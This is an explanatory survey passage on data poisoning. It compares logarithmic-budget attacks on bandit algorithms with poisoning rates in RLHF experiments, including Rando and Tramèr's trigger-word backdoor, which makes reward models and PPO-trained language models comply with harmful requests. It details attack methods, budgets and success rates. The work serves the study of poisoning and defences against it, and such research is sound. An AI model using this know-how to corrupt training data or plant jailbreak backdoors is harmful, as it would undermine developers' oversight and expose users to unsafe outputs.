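# Attack Budgets in Bandit Theory and Poisoning Rates in RLHF Experiments

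## What does each field mean by a poisoning budget?

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a machine-learning system learns from. An attacker with no access to a system's code may still be able to change what it does by falsifying the clicks, ratings or judgements used to train it. Two research fields have asked how much falsified feedback this takes. One studies bandits, simple algorithms that learn by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. The other studies language models trained on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers in both fields write about the attacker's "budget" or "cost", but they use the words for at least four different quantities.

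### Bandits, arms and regret

For example, a news site might have three articles that could go at the top of its front page. Its software picks one for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks on it, but the visit gives no information about the other two. This is a bandit problem, in which the articles are the arms, each visitor is a round, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a player facing a row of them must repeatedly choose which one to play. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives website design as a modern example. Researchers have studied the problem since 1933, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019).

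In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed average reward, unknown to the learner, and individual rewards vary randomly around it. Suppose that 10% of visitors would click on article A, 6% on article B and 4% on article C. The learner has to show all three often enough to discover the ranking, but showing B or C brings fewer clicks on average than showing A. A common algorithm, ε-greedy, shows the article with the highest click rate so far in most rounds and a random one in the rest, and it picks at random less often as time passes. Another, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each article's observed click rate, larger for articles it has rarely shown, and shows the article with the highest total.

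The usual yardstick is regret, the reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best arm:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_j \mu_j-\mu_{I_t}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu_j$ is the average reward of arm $j$, and $I_t$ is the arm the learner picked in round $t$. This version is called pseudo-regret because it compares the learner with the arm that has the highest average reward, not the arm that did best on the rewards drawn. Showing article C to 1,000 visitors adds 60 clicks of regret. A good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2 and that of 1,000,000 is about 13.8, so a hundred times as many visitors increase regret by only about half.

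Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, placed an attacker between the visitors and the learner. In each round the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the true reward $r_t^0$, subtracts an amount $\alpha_t$, and passes on $r_t=r_t^0-\alpha_t$. The learner cannot detect the change. The attacker wants to promote an inferior target arm, such as article C, and succeeds if the learner picks it in all but a vanishing share of the rounds. One of Jun and colleagues' examples is political news, where an attacker could make sure that readers from one camp always see articles that harden or convert their opinions.

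### How preferences train a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable solutions.

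RLHF starts from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better response. Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). A label flip swaps the preferred and rejected responses without changing their text.

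To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

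When two responses have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the better response rises to 73% when its reward is one point higher and 88% when it is two points higher. Even with a two-point lead, honest raters choose the worse response 12% of the time, and a single label of that kind can't be distinguished from one that an attacker flipped.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises

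$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. If the current scores put the preferred response two points ahead, the pair adds about 0.13 to this average before division by the number of pairs. Flip its label and it adds about 2.13, and training now pushes the two scores towards each other. One flipped pair pulls against every honest pair that bears on the same features of the responses.

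Developers then most often turn to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model, which the literature calls the policy $\pi$, writes responses; the reward model scores them; and PPO shifts the policy a little towards the responses with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

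where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. No person labels anything at this stage. An attacker among the annotators can therefore no longer mislabel a response directly, as Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out; whatever influence remains has to pass through the reward model and the prompts.

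Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the PPO objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

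The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

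Training on the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, directly from the pairs. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. The gradient of the loss weights each pair by how badly the current model misorders it, so a flipped pair gets the most weight when the model would otherwise have ranked the two responses correctly by a wide margin.

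### One dataset or many rounds

Most experiments on poisoned preferences train on a fixed dataset, with all labels collected before training begins. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) call this offline RLHF in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. PPO also counts as offline when the reward model comes from one finished dataset, because nobody collects new preferences on the responses the language model writes during training.

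Online RLHF alternates between collecting preferences and training the model. In each round, as Dong and colleagues describe it, the developers update the model on all the preferences gathered so far, sample prompts, generate two responses to each with the current model or a pair of current models, obtain a label for each pair, and add the new pairs to the dataset. When the updates use DPO, the procedure is called iterative DPO. The Claude and Llama 2 projects used online rounds with PPO. Because human labels are expensive, Dong and colleagues replaced human raters with a preference model trained beforehand on public datasets.

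The argument for collecting fresh data is that a fixed dataset covers only a small part of what the model may come to write. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from the Claude project in which the average ratio between the trained and the starting model's probabilities exceeded $e^{25}$, roughly 70 billion. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that further rounds of DPO on fresh data improved the trade-off between reward and drift, and that fresh data helped the model far more than a larger amount of offline data.

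Online RLHF is also the version that looks most like a bandit. In one kind of bandit, the dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms per round and sees only which one wins, so preferences take the place of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues note that labels in a dueling bandit arrive while the learner is choosing, whereas language models usually learn from a batch labelled earlier.

### Attacks with and without a trigger

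The poisoning budget an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's goal. In a backdoor attack, the poisoning changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the prompt. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. They wanted the model to behave safely for anyone who did not know the trigger, which also makes the attack hard to detect.

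A default-behaviour attack has no trigger. The attacker flips labels but leaves the prompts unchanged, trying to change how the model answers ordinary users. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that use a trigger ("backdoor") with default-behaviour attacks ("non-backdoor") and found the default-behaviour kind much harder to carry out. One plausible reason is that few honest pairs contain the trigger, while on ordinary prompts the flipped labels have to outweigh honest labels for similar requests.

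### Four quantities under one name

Bandit theorists mostly measure an attacker's budget by the summed size of reward changes. Jun and colleagues use $\sum_t|\alpha_t|$, where $\alpha_t$ is the attacker's change to the reward that the learner received in round $t$. Since $\alpha_t$ may be any real number, one round can account for a large part of the total. Work on defences uses a similar measure. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) sums the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, including arms that the learner did not pick, so changes that the learner never sees can count towards the total.

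Other papers count corrupted rounds and ignore the size of each corruption. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) compare this count with the total size of the corruption and note that the two are equal in their setting, where each round has one binary label and every flip has size 1.

The standard measure in the theory of preference poisoning is the number of flipped labels. Yang and colleagues use it in two ways. In one formulation, the attacker looks for the smallest set of flips that produces the desired model, and the size of that set is the cost. In the other, the attacker may flip at most $K$ labels. Their later paper on defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), assumes the defender knows the upper bound $K$ but not which labels are false. An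 experiment that reports a successful attack with 500 flips establishes neither the fewest flips needed nor the most an attacker could make. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can often replace an existing set of flips with a smaller one that has the same effect.

A count also hides the fact that some flips affect training more than others. For a simplified class of DPO models, in which the preference for a response depends linearly on its features, flipping a pair shifts the training gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features, so flipping a pair of nearly identical responses has almost no effect.

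The experiments on actual language models report a poisoning rate, which is the number of corrupted preference pairs divided by the total number of pairs in the training set. In the dataset that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, with 42,537 pairs, a rate of 0.5% means about 212 pairs. Some theoretical work also sets the budget as a fraction. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), the attacker inspects the $N$ pairs in advance and may alter up to $\varepsilon N$ of them in any way, changing responses as well as labels. When an attacker adds pairs instead of altering existing ones, the total includes the added pairs, so 1,000 false pairs added to 10,000 honest ones make a rate of 9.1%, not 10%.

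One small attack can produce all four figures. Suppose the news site trains a language model to write headlines. Every day for 100 days, the model writes ten pairs of headlines, and readers label each pair +1 if the first headline is better and −1 if the second is. That makes 100 rounds and 1,000 preference pairs. An attacker flips two labels on one day and one label on each of three other days. The last column of the table shows the figures if the site carries on for 1,000 days with no further attacks.

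| Quantity | After 100 days | After 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Summed size of changes | 10 | 10 |
| Corrupted rounds | 4 | 4 |
| Flipped labels | 5 | 5 |
| Fraction of the dataset | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The summed size is 10 because a flip from +1 to −1 is a change of 2. Kusaka and colleagues use this coding in one of their cost formulas. With labels of 0 and 1, the summed size of the same attack would be 5. Only four rounds are corrupted because two of the flips fell on the same day. The fraction is the only one of the four measures that falls as honest data accumulate.

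### The apparent gap

Bandit theorists have proved that an attacker can make a learner choose the target arm almost always. The attacker's total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the corrupted share of rounds shrinks towards zero. In experiments on language models trained from preferences, attackers have mostly needed a poisoning rate between half a percent and several percent, and a far higher rate when they used no trigger.

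There are three possible explanations for the difference. The reward model may smooth out small corruptions because it fits a single scoring function to all the pairs at once. Training in large batches may dilute them because each update averages over many pairs, most of them uncorrupted. Or the difference may come from the attackers. The attacker in the bandit proofs watches the learner and chooses each corruption accordingly, while those in the language-model experiments corrupted the dataset once, before training, and could not adapt.

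## Why can a bandit algorithm be steered with a logarithmic budget?

Every good bandit algorithm soon chooses arms that look bad only rarely. An attacker who makes every arm except the target look bad therefore has to falsify rewards only on those rare choices. Jun and colleagues first showed this for an attacker who knows the true average reward of every arm. No real attacker would know these averages, and most of their paper shows how to do nearly as well without them.

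### An attacker who knows the averages

Number the arms 1 to $K$ and let arm $K$ be the target. In the oracle attack, the attacker leaves the reward alone whenever the learner picks the target. When the learner picks any other arm $i$, the attacker subtracts

$$\Delta_i^{\epsilon}=\max(\mu_i-\mu_K+\epsilon,\;0)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. This brings the arm's average down to at least $\epsilon$ below the target's. With $\epsilon$ at one percentage point, an attacker promoting article C (4% click rate) on the news site has to make A (10%) and B (6%) both look like 3% articles, for instance by deleting 70% of the clicks on A and half of those on B.

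The learner now faces an ordinary bandit problem in which C really is the best article. The rewards still vary randomly around fixed averages, so the learner's regret guarantee still holds, only for the altered rewards. In the altered problem, regret is the number of times the learner picks each non-target arm multiplied by that arm's shortfall, and every shortfall is at least $\epsilon$. Write $N_i(T)$ for the number of times the learner picks arm $i$ in $T$ rounds. If regret is at most $c\ln T$ for some constant $c$, then

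$$\epsilon\sum_{i\neq K}\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]\;\le\;\text{Regret}(T)\;\le\;c\ln T
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\sum_{i\neq K}\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]\;\le\;\frac{c}{\epsilon}\ln T$$

The algorithm picks the target arm in all the other rounds. The attacker changes the reward only when the algorithm picks a non-target arm, by at most $\Delta_i^{\epsilon}$ each time, so the total size of the changes also grows logarithmically with $T$.

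Raising the target's reward would also make it look best, but the total change to the rewards would grow linearly with $T$, because a successful attack makes the learner pick the target in almost every round and the attacker would have to raise the reward each time. Suppose the site has a million visitors and shows A and B to 10,000 each. Lowering their click rates to 3% takes about 1,000 deleted clicks. Raising C's from 4% to 11% takes about 68,600 fake clicks if the site shows C to the remaining 980,000 visitors. Adding many fake clicks at the start would not reduce this total. The average of $n$ rewards rises by the total added divided by $n$, so keeping C's click rate seven points too high after $n$ showings takes $0.07n$ extra clicks. The same arithmetic applies to A, but its $n$ stays small because the site rarely shows A.

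### Attacks that estimate the averages

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' average rewards could subtract the same constant from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues proved that this works if and only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm. The attacker would have to guess that gap, and a guess high enough to be safe would corrupt some arms' rewards more than necessary.

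Their main attacks use an estimate instead. The attacker sees the true rewards before altering them and can keep an honest average for each arm. How far could such an average be from the truth? Jun and colleagues use the margin

$$\beta(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{\pi^2Kn^2}{3\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of rewards in the average and $\sigma$ measures how widely single rewards scatter around the true mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's honest average stays within $\beta(n)$ of its true mean in every round. The margin shrinks as $n$ grows.

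When an ε-greedy learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to put that arm's average at least $2\beta(N_K)$ below the target's, where $N_K$ is the number of times the learner has picked the target. If the arm's average is already that low, the attacker subtracts nothing. With high probability, the target's average won't later fall by more than $2\beta(N_K)$, so it stays the highest. The learner then picks the target whenever it isn't choosing at random.

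That leaves the random choices, which the attacker can't influence. If the probability of a random choice falls in proportion to $1/t$, as is standard, the learner randomly picks each arm only about $\ln T$ times, up to a constant factor. Ignoring terms in $\log\log T$, the total size of the attacker's changes grows as $(\sum_i\Delta_i)\log T+\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap by which arm $i$ beats the target (zero if it doesn't). In a simulation with two arms, a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, the learner chose the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, and in six rounds without the attack.

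### The UCB attack, worked through

UCB makes no random choices. In the version that Jun and colleagues attacked, the learner tries each arm once, and from then on an arm's score is

$$\hat\mu_i+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far and the second term is the bonus. The attacker does nothing during the initial round of trials. After that, each time the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward by the smallest amount that puts the arm's average at least $2\beta(N_K)+\Delta_0$ below the target's. The attacker chooses the extra margin $\Delta_0$.

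When will the learner come back to that arm? The $2\beta$ covers any drift in the target's average, so the arm still trails by at least $\Delta_0$, and only the bonus can make up the difference. The learner therefore returns only if

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}>\Delta_0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N_i<\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln t$$

Once the learner has picked the arm about $(9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\ln T$ times, the bonus is too small to bring it back before round $T$. With the first few picks included, Jun and colleagues' theorem limits the total number of non-target picks, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to

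$$(K-1)\left(2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln T\right)$$

With $\Delta_0=\sigma$ this becomes $(K-1)(2+9\ln T)$. The table gives its value for 42,537 rounds, the number of pairs in the preference dataset that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, and for a million rounds.

| Arms | Rounds | Most non-target picks | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42,537 | 98 | 0.23% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 126 | 0.013% |
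| 20 | 42,537 | 1,860 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 0.24% |

The attacker never touches a target reward, so these figures are also upper limits on the number of corrupted rounds.

With two arms and a million rounds, the learner sees at most 126 rewards from the better arm, and the attacker could alter every one after the first. The attacker does so essentially whenever the arm's average would otherwise be too high, so almost everything the learner knows about the better arm may be corrupt. The budget is small because the learner stops picking that arm. The 999,874 or more untouched rewards all come from the target arm, so they do nothing to correct the learner's view of the better one.

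The number of arms matters as much as the logarithm. With 20 arms the limit is 19 times as high as with two, which is several percent of the rounds when there are 42,537 of them. The ratio of noise to margin matters even more, because it is squared. If the attacker could manage a margin of only a tenth of $\sigma$, the limit for a single non-target arm would be about 9,600 picks, or 23% of those rounds, even though it still grows logarithmically in $T$.

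An attacker who can change rewards by any amount does better with a larger margin $\Delta_0$, which reduces the number of non-target picks but makes each correction larger. With two arms, a gap of 1, noise of $\sigma=0.1$ and $\Delta_0=\sigma$, the theorem limits the summed size of the changes to about 129 over 42,537 rounds at $\delta=0.05$. Raising the target arm's rewards instead would take more than 42,000. If the attacker knows the number of rounds $T$ in advance, the margin that minimizes the summed size is of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, and the summed size then grows only with $\sqrt{\log T}$. This is less than the oracle attack needs, because the oracle attack makes no use of how UCB works.

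In one simulation of 10 million rounds, the attacked UCB learner picked the target in all but two. The attacker left rewards in the initial trials alone, so it changed the reward in at most one of those two rounds. Jun and colleagues explain that the early changes are large and leave the target with the best score for a very long time. Changes that large are possible only because their model doesn't limit their size. Their paper leaves bounded or discrete rewards, such as clicks, to later work.

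### Unknown learners and the lowest possible cost

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) showed that the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner runs. As before, the attacker tracks the average of each arm's unaltered rewards. Whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward by the estimated gap between that arm and the target, plus the error margins of both averages. With high probability, this reduction is at least the true gap every time, so the target looks best to any learner. If the learner's regret is logarithmic, so is the total size of the changes. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, this total was slightly larger than for Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy and much larger than for their attack on UCB.

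*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) examines how little corruption an attack on UCB needs. If the attacker knows $T$, it can lower each non-target arm's single reward during the initial trials to somewhat more than $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$ below the target's. Before round $T$, the bonus for an arm with one observation never exceeds $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$, so the learner doesn't return to that arm. With two arms, a gap of 1, noise of 0.1 and 42,537 rounds, the attacker would corrupt one round, by an amount between 2 and 3.

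When the learner may run for any length of time, Zuo's attacker widens the margin by 10% each time the learner picks a non-target arm again. UCB's bonus grows so slowly with time that the margin soon overtakes it. Under the proof's bound, the learner picks each non-target arm at most 13 times in 42,537 rounds and at most 14 times in a million. The total size of the attacker's changes grows with $\sqrt{\log T}$.

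Zuo also proved that an attacker needs a total change of order $\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ to keep UCB away from the better of two arms in most rounds. This lower bound matches the attack's budget up to factors of $\log\log T$. The minimum for ε-greedy is higher, of order $\Delta\log T$, because random exploration makes the learner sample the better arm about $\log T$ times whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has to hold down the average of all those samples. Zuo concluded that UCB may be the most easily exploited of the common algorithms.

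### Learners that assume no fixed averages

In adversarial bandits, rewards can follow any sequence instead of having fixed averages. They are usually written as losses between 0 and 1. The standard algorithm, Exp3, chooses arms at random, favouring those with low past losses. Its regret grows with $\sqrt T$, and no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in this setting.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) gives an attack on any learner whose regret grows no faster than $T^a$ for some $a$ between ½ and 1. Whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker raises the loss to 1, the maximum, and the target's losses are left unchanged. If the target's losses never exceed $1-\rho$, each non-target pick adds at least $\rho$ to the learner's regret on the altered losses. A learner with regret of at most $MT^a$ can therefore make at most $MT^a/\rho$ such picks.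 This is the oracle argument with a $T^a$ regret bound in place of a logarithmic one.

The attack needs a noticeably larger budget under this weaker guarantee. Ma and Zhou simulated Exp3 with two arms, a target whose loss was always 0.5 and a better arm whose loss was always 0. The share of rounds the attacker corrupted fell slowly towards zero as the learner ran for longer, from 18.5% for 1,000 rounds to 8.7% for 10,000, 3.7% for 100,000 and 1.5% for a million.

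If the target arm has the maximum loss of 1 in every round, the attacker can't make the other arms look worse, so it also has to lower the target's loss a little each time the learner picks it, by an amount that shrinks over time. Against a learner like Exp3, the summed size of the changes then grows with $T^{3/4}$. In Ma and Zhou's simulation of a million rounds, the changes added up to about 114,000, and the learner picked the target 92.4% of the time. The attack is sublinear in the summed size of the changes but not in the number of corrupted rounds, since the attacker alters a loss in every round.

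Ma and Zhou proved that any attack designed to work without knowing the algorithm needs a budget of at least order $T^a$ against some learners. Their method reaches this minimum when the target's losses are bounded away from 1. When they are not, it remains unknown whether another attack could succeed with a smaller budget than theirs.

### Adding fake records

On a real website, an attacker can rarely change what other people click, but can much more easily register fake accounts and submit false ratings. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore models an attacker who can't alter genuine feedback but can add fake records. Each fake record names an arm and gives a reward within the valid range, and the learner treats it like any other record. The paper measures the attack budget both as the number of fake records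 and as the summed distance between each fake reward and the true average reward of its arm.

The attack on UCB exploits the slow growth of the bonus. Suppose the learner has $n$ records for an arm, and the attacker pushes the arm's average below the target's by $2\beta(N_K)+3\sigma\delta_0$, where $\delta_0$ sets the margin. The learner won't choose the arm again until the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ exceeds $3\sigma\delta_0$, which can happen only after round $e^{n\delta_0^2}$. If $n=\ln T/\delta_0^2$, that round is $T$, the end of the run. So the attacker waits until the learner has tried the arm that many times, then adds one batch of the lowest valid rewards.

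To lower the arm's average from 0.8 to 0.4, the attacker needs a batch of as many fake zeros as there are honest records. With $\delta_0=0.2$ and a million rounds, the attacker would wait for 346 honest records and add 346 zeros. In this model, real feedback on the better arm stays in the dataset, so the attacker has to outweigh it. This takes few fake records only because the learner stops collecting real ones for that arm.

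Zeng and colleagues tested this on ten films with ratings from the MovieLens dataset and made the least popular film the target. Over a million rounds, the learner chose it 99.68% of the time. The nine other films, at 346 honest picks each, account for 0.31% of the rounds, which is almost all of the remainder. An attacker limited to ten fake records per film at a time, with a waiting period between batches, achieved the same result. When the researchers added the same fake records at random times, the learner chose the target only 0.02% of the time, probably because a popular film gathers so many genuine ratings that a few hundred zeros hardly move its average unless they come early.

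The proof assumes that fake rewards can go at least $3\beta(1)+3\sigma\delta_0$ below the target's true average. With the film experiment's settings, that is more than 5, which is impossible for clicks or ratings between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues say that a milder condition, which has to hold only when the attacker injects records, is enough in practice. For binary feedback, the experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem as stated. Zeng and colleagues also assume that the learner accepts every record without filtering.

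### What the attackers see and control

The attackers differ in how much they know beforehand and what they may change.

| Attack | Knows beforehand | Sees during the run | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle attack (Jun and colleagues) | Every arm's average reward | The arm picked in each round | That round's reward, by any amount |
| Attacks on ε-greedy and UCB (Jun and colleagues) | The algorithm and the noise level | The arm picked and its true reward | That round's reward, by any amount |
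| General attack (Liu and Shroff) | The noise level | The arm picked and its true reward | That round's reward, by any amount |
| Near-optimal attack (Zuo) | That the learner runs UCB, and the noise level | The arm picked and its true reward | That round's reward, by any amount |
| Attack on adversarial bandits (Ma and Zhou) | How fast the learner's regret grows | The arm picked and its true loss | That round's loss, between 0 and 1 |
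| Fake records on UCB (Zeng and colleagues) | The algorithm, the noise level and the length of the run | The records for each arm | No genuine reward, but can add valid fake ones for any arm |

Ma and Zhou's attacker alters the losses by a rule fixed before the first round and never studies the learner's behaviour, but it has to know which arm the learner has just picked. Liu and Shroff attribute the success of their own attack to the same advantage of moving after the learner has chosen. Researchers who built learners to resist corruption assumed an attacker who has to commit before the learner chooses.

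The small attack budget also depends on the learner controlling which data it collects. Zeng and colleagues considered a learner that keeps receiving genuine feedback on an arm without picking it, for example from visitors who find article A through a search engine. If this extra feedback grows more slowly than the number of rounds, a sublinear budget is still enough for the attack. If it arrives at a steady rate, the attacker may need a budget proportional to $T$. They compare this to a defence by Zuo that smooths the learner's responses but has linear regret even without an attack. Some linear bandits, where the arms share features, also protect the learner because an attacker can't lower the other arms' rewards without lowering the target's as well.

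## How much poisoned preference data did the experiments need?

In six studies of poisoned preference data published between 2023 and October 2026, attacks worked at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the attacker wanted the model to do. The rest depends largely on whether the researchers measured the effect in the reward model's scores or in the language model's final text.

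### A trigger word in the reward model

Later researchers mostly compare their results with those of Rando and Tramèr (2023). Rando and Tramèr used harmless-base, a part of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It contains 42,537 pairs of responses, and annotators had marked the less harmful response in each pair. Rando and Tramèr picked some pairs at random, and in each one they added a trigger word to the end of the prompt and flipped the label. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, built from Meta's open Llama 2 models.

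In testing, each reward model scored about 2,200 held-out pairs twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added to every prompt. A model gets a pair right when it gives the higher score to the response the human annotator preferred.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | 7B accuracy, no trigger | 7B accuracy, trigger | 13B accuracy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
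| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. A reward model that normally gets 73% right would score about 27% if the trigger reversed all its judgements. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the trigger roughly cancels the model's judgement and tips it slightly towards the harmful response. Reversing its judgement almost completely takes a rate of 4% to 5%. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model misjudged triggered pairs by wider margins as the rate rose, which matters for the next stage because PPO responds to the size of the reward.

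Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall at any poisoning rate, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not notice the attack. In one place Rando and Tramèr give the lowest rate as 0.05%, with 212 pairs. This is a misprint for 0.5%, the rate in their results, since 0.05% of the dataset would be only 21 pairs.

Six other trigger strings, one of them a single token, gave similar results in the 7B model. Choosing the pairs more carefully helped only at some poisoning rates. Rando and Tramèr simulated an oracle attacker who poisons the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness according to a clean reward model. At a 3% rate, this attacker lowered accuracy on triggered prompts to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random pairs. At 0.5%, random pairs worked better, lowering accuracy to 42.5%, compared with 49.1% for the oracle.

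### From the reward model to the language model

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train language models of both sizes with PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts). They collected answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. Before scoring, they deleted the trigger from the prompt so that only the answer could affect the result.

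The backdoor appeared in both model sizes at 5% poisoning, about 2,127 pairs, and grew stronger at 10%. In Rando and Tramèr's published sample answers, models poisoned at 4% still refused triggered requests, while the 13B model poisoned at 5% complied. The final model therefore needed ten times the poisoning rate that had pushed the reward model's accuracy below chance.

Part of the reason may be that the trigger rarely came up during PPO. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the prompts from the preference data, as Anthropic's researchers had described doing. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one PPO prompt in 200 contains the trigger, so the language model gets few chances to produce a harmful answer and receive a high reward for it. At 5%, one prompt in 20 contains the trigger. If developers drew fresh prompts for PPO, the trigger might never appear.

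Rando and Tramèr also tried several variations at 3%, about 1,276 pairs:

- **Two epochs of PPO.** The attack now succeeded, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with one epoch. The model had met about 2,550 triggered prompts in total, more than in the 5% run. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. The second epoch repeated the same prompts, however, so the comparison doesn't separate the rate from the number of distinct poisoned prompts.
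- **One harmful topic.** Poisoning only conversations about murder succeeded, and the backdoor worked well on that topic but spread little to others.
- **Oracle selection.** Rando and Tramèr claim no success at 3% for an attacker who picks the most harmful pairs across all topics. Pathmanathan and colleagues later cited this experiment as evidence that selecting pairs by reward difference does not make poisoning more efficient under PPO.
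- **Training for helpfulness as well.** Adding the helpfulness half of the dataset made no difference to how far the backdoor spread.

Their 5% figure also depends on the training set-up in other ways. Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as a brittle process that can easily produce useless text. They tuned the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent this, but it did not always work. In their published samples, both models poisoned at 10% answer ordinary requests with only an ellipsis. A clean reward model can score such an answer as harmless, so at 10% the scores are weaker evidence than they appear that the models stayed safe without the trigger.

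The experiments also included 7B models trained only on the preferred responses, with no reward model or PPO. Even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, this training produced no backdoor that generalised to new prompts and topics. PPO therefore raised the poisoning rate needed for a backdoor, but also let the backdoor generalise once the model had learned it.

### Choosing the pairs that matter most to DPO

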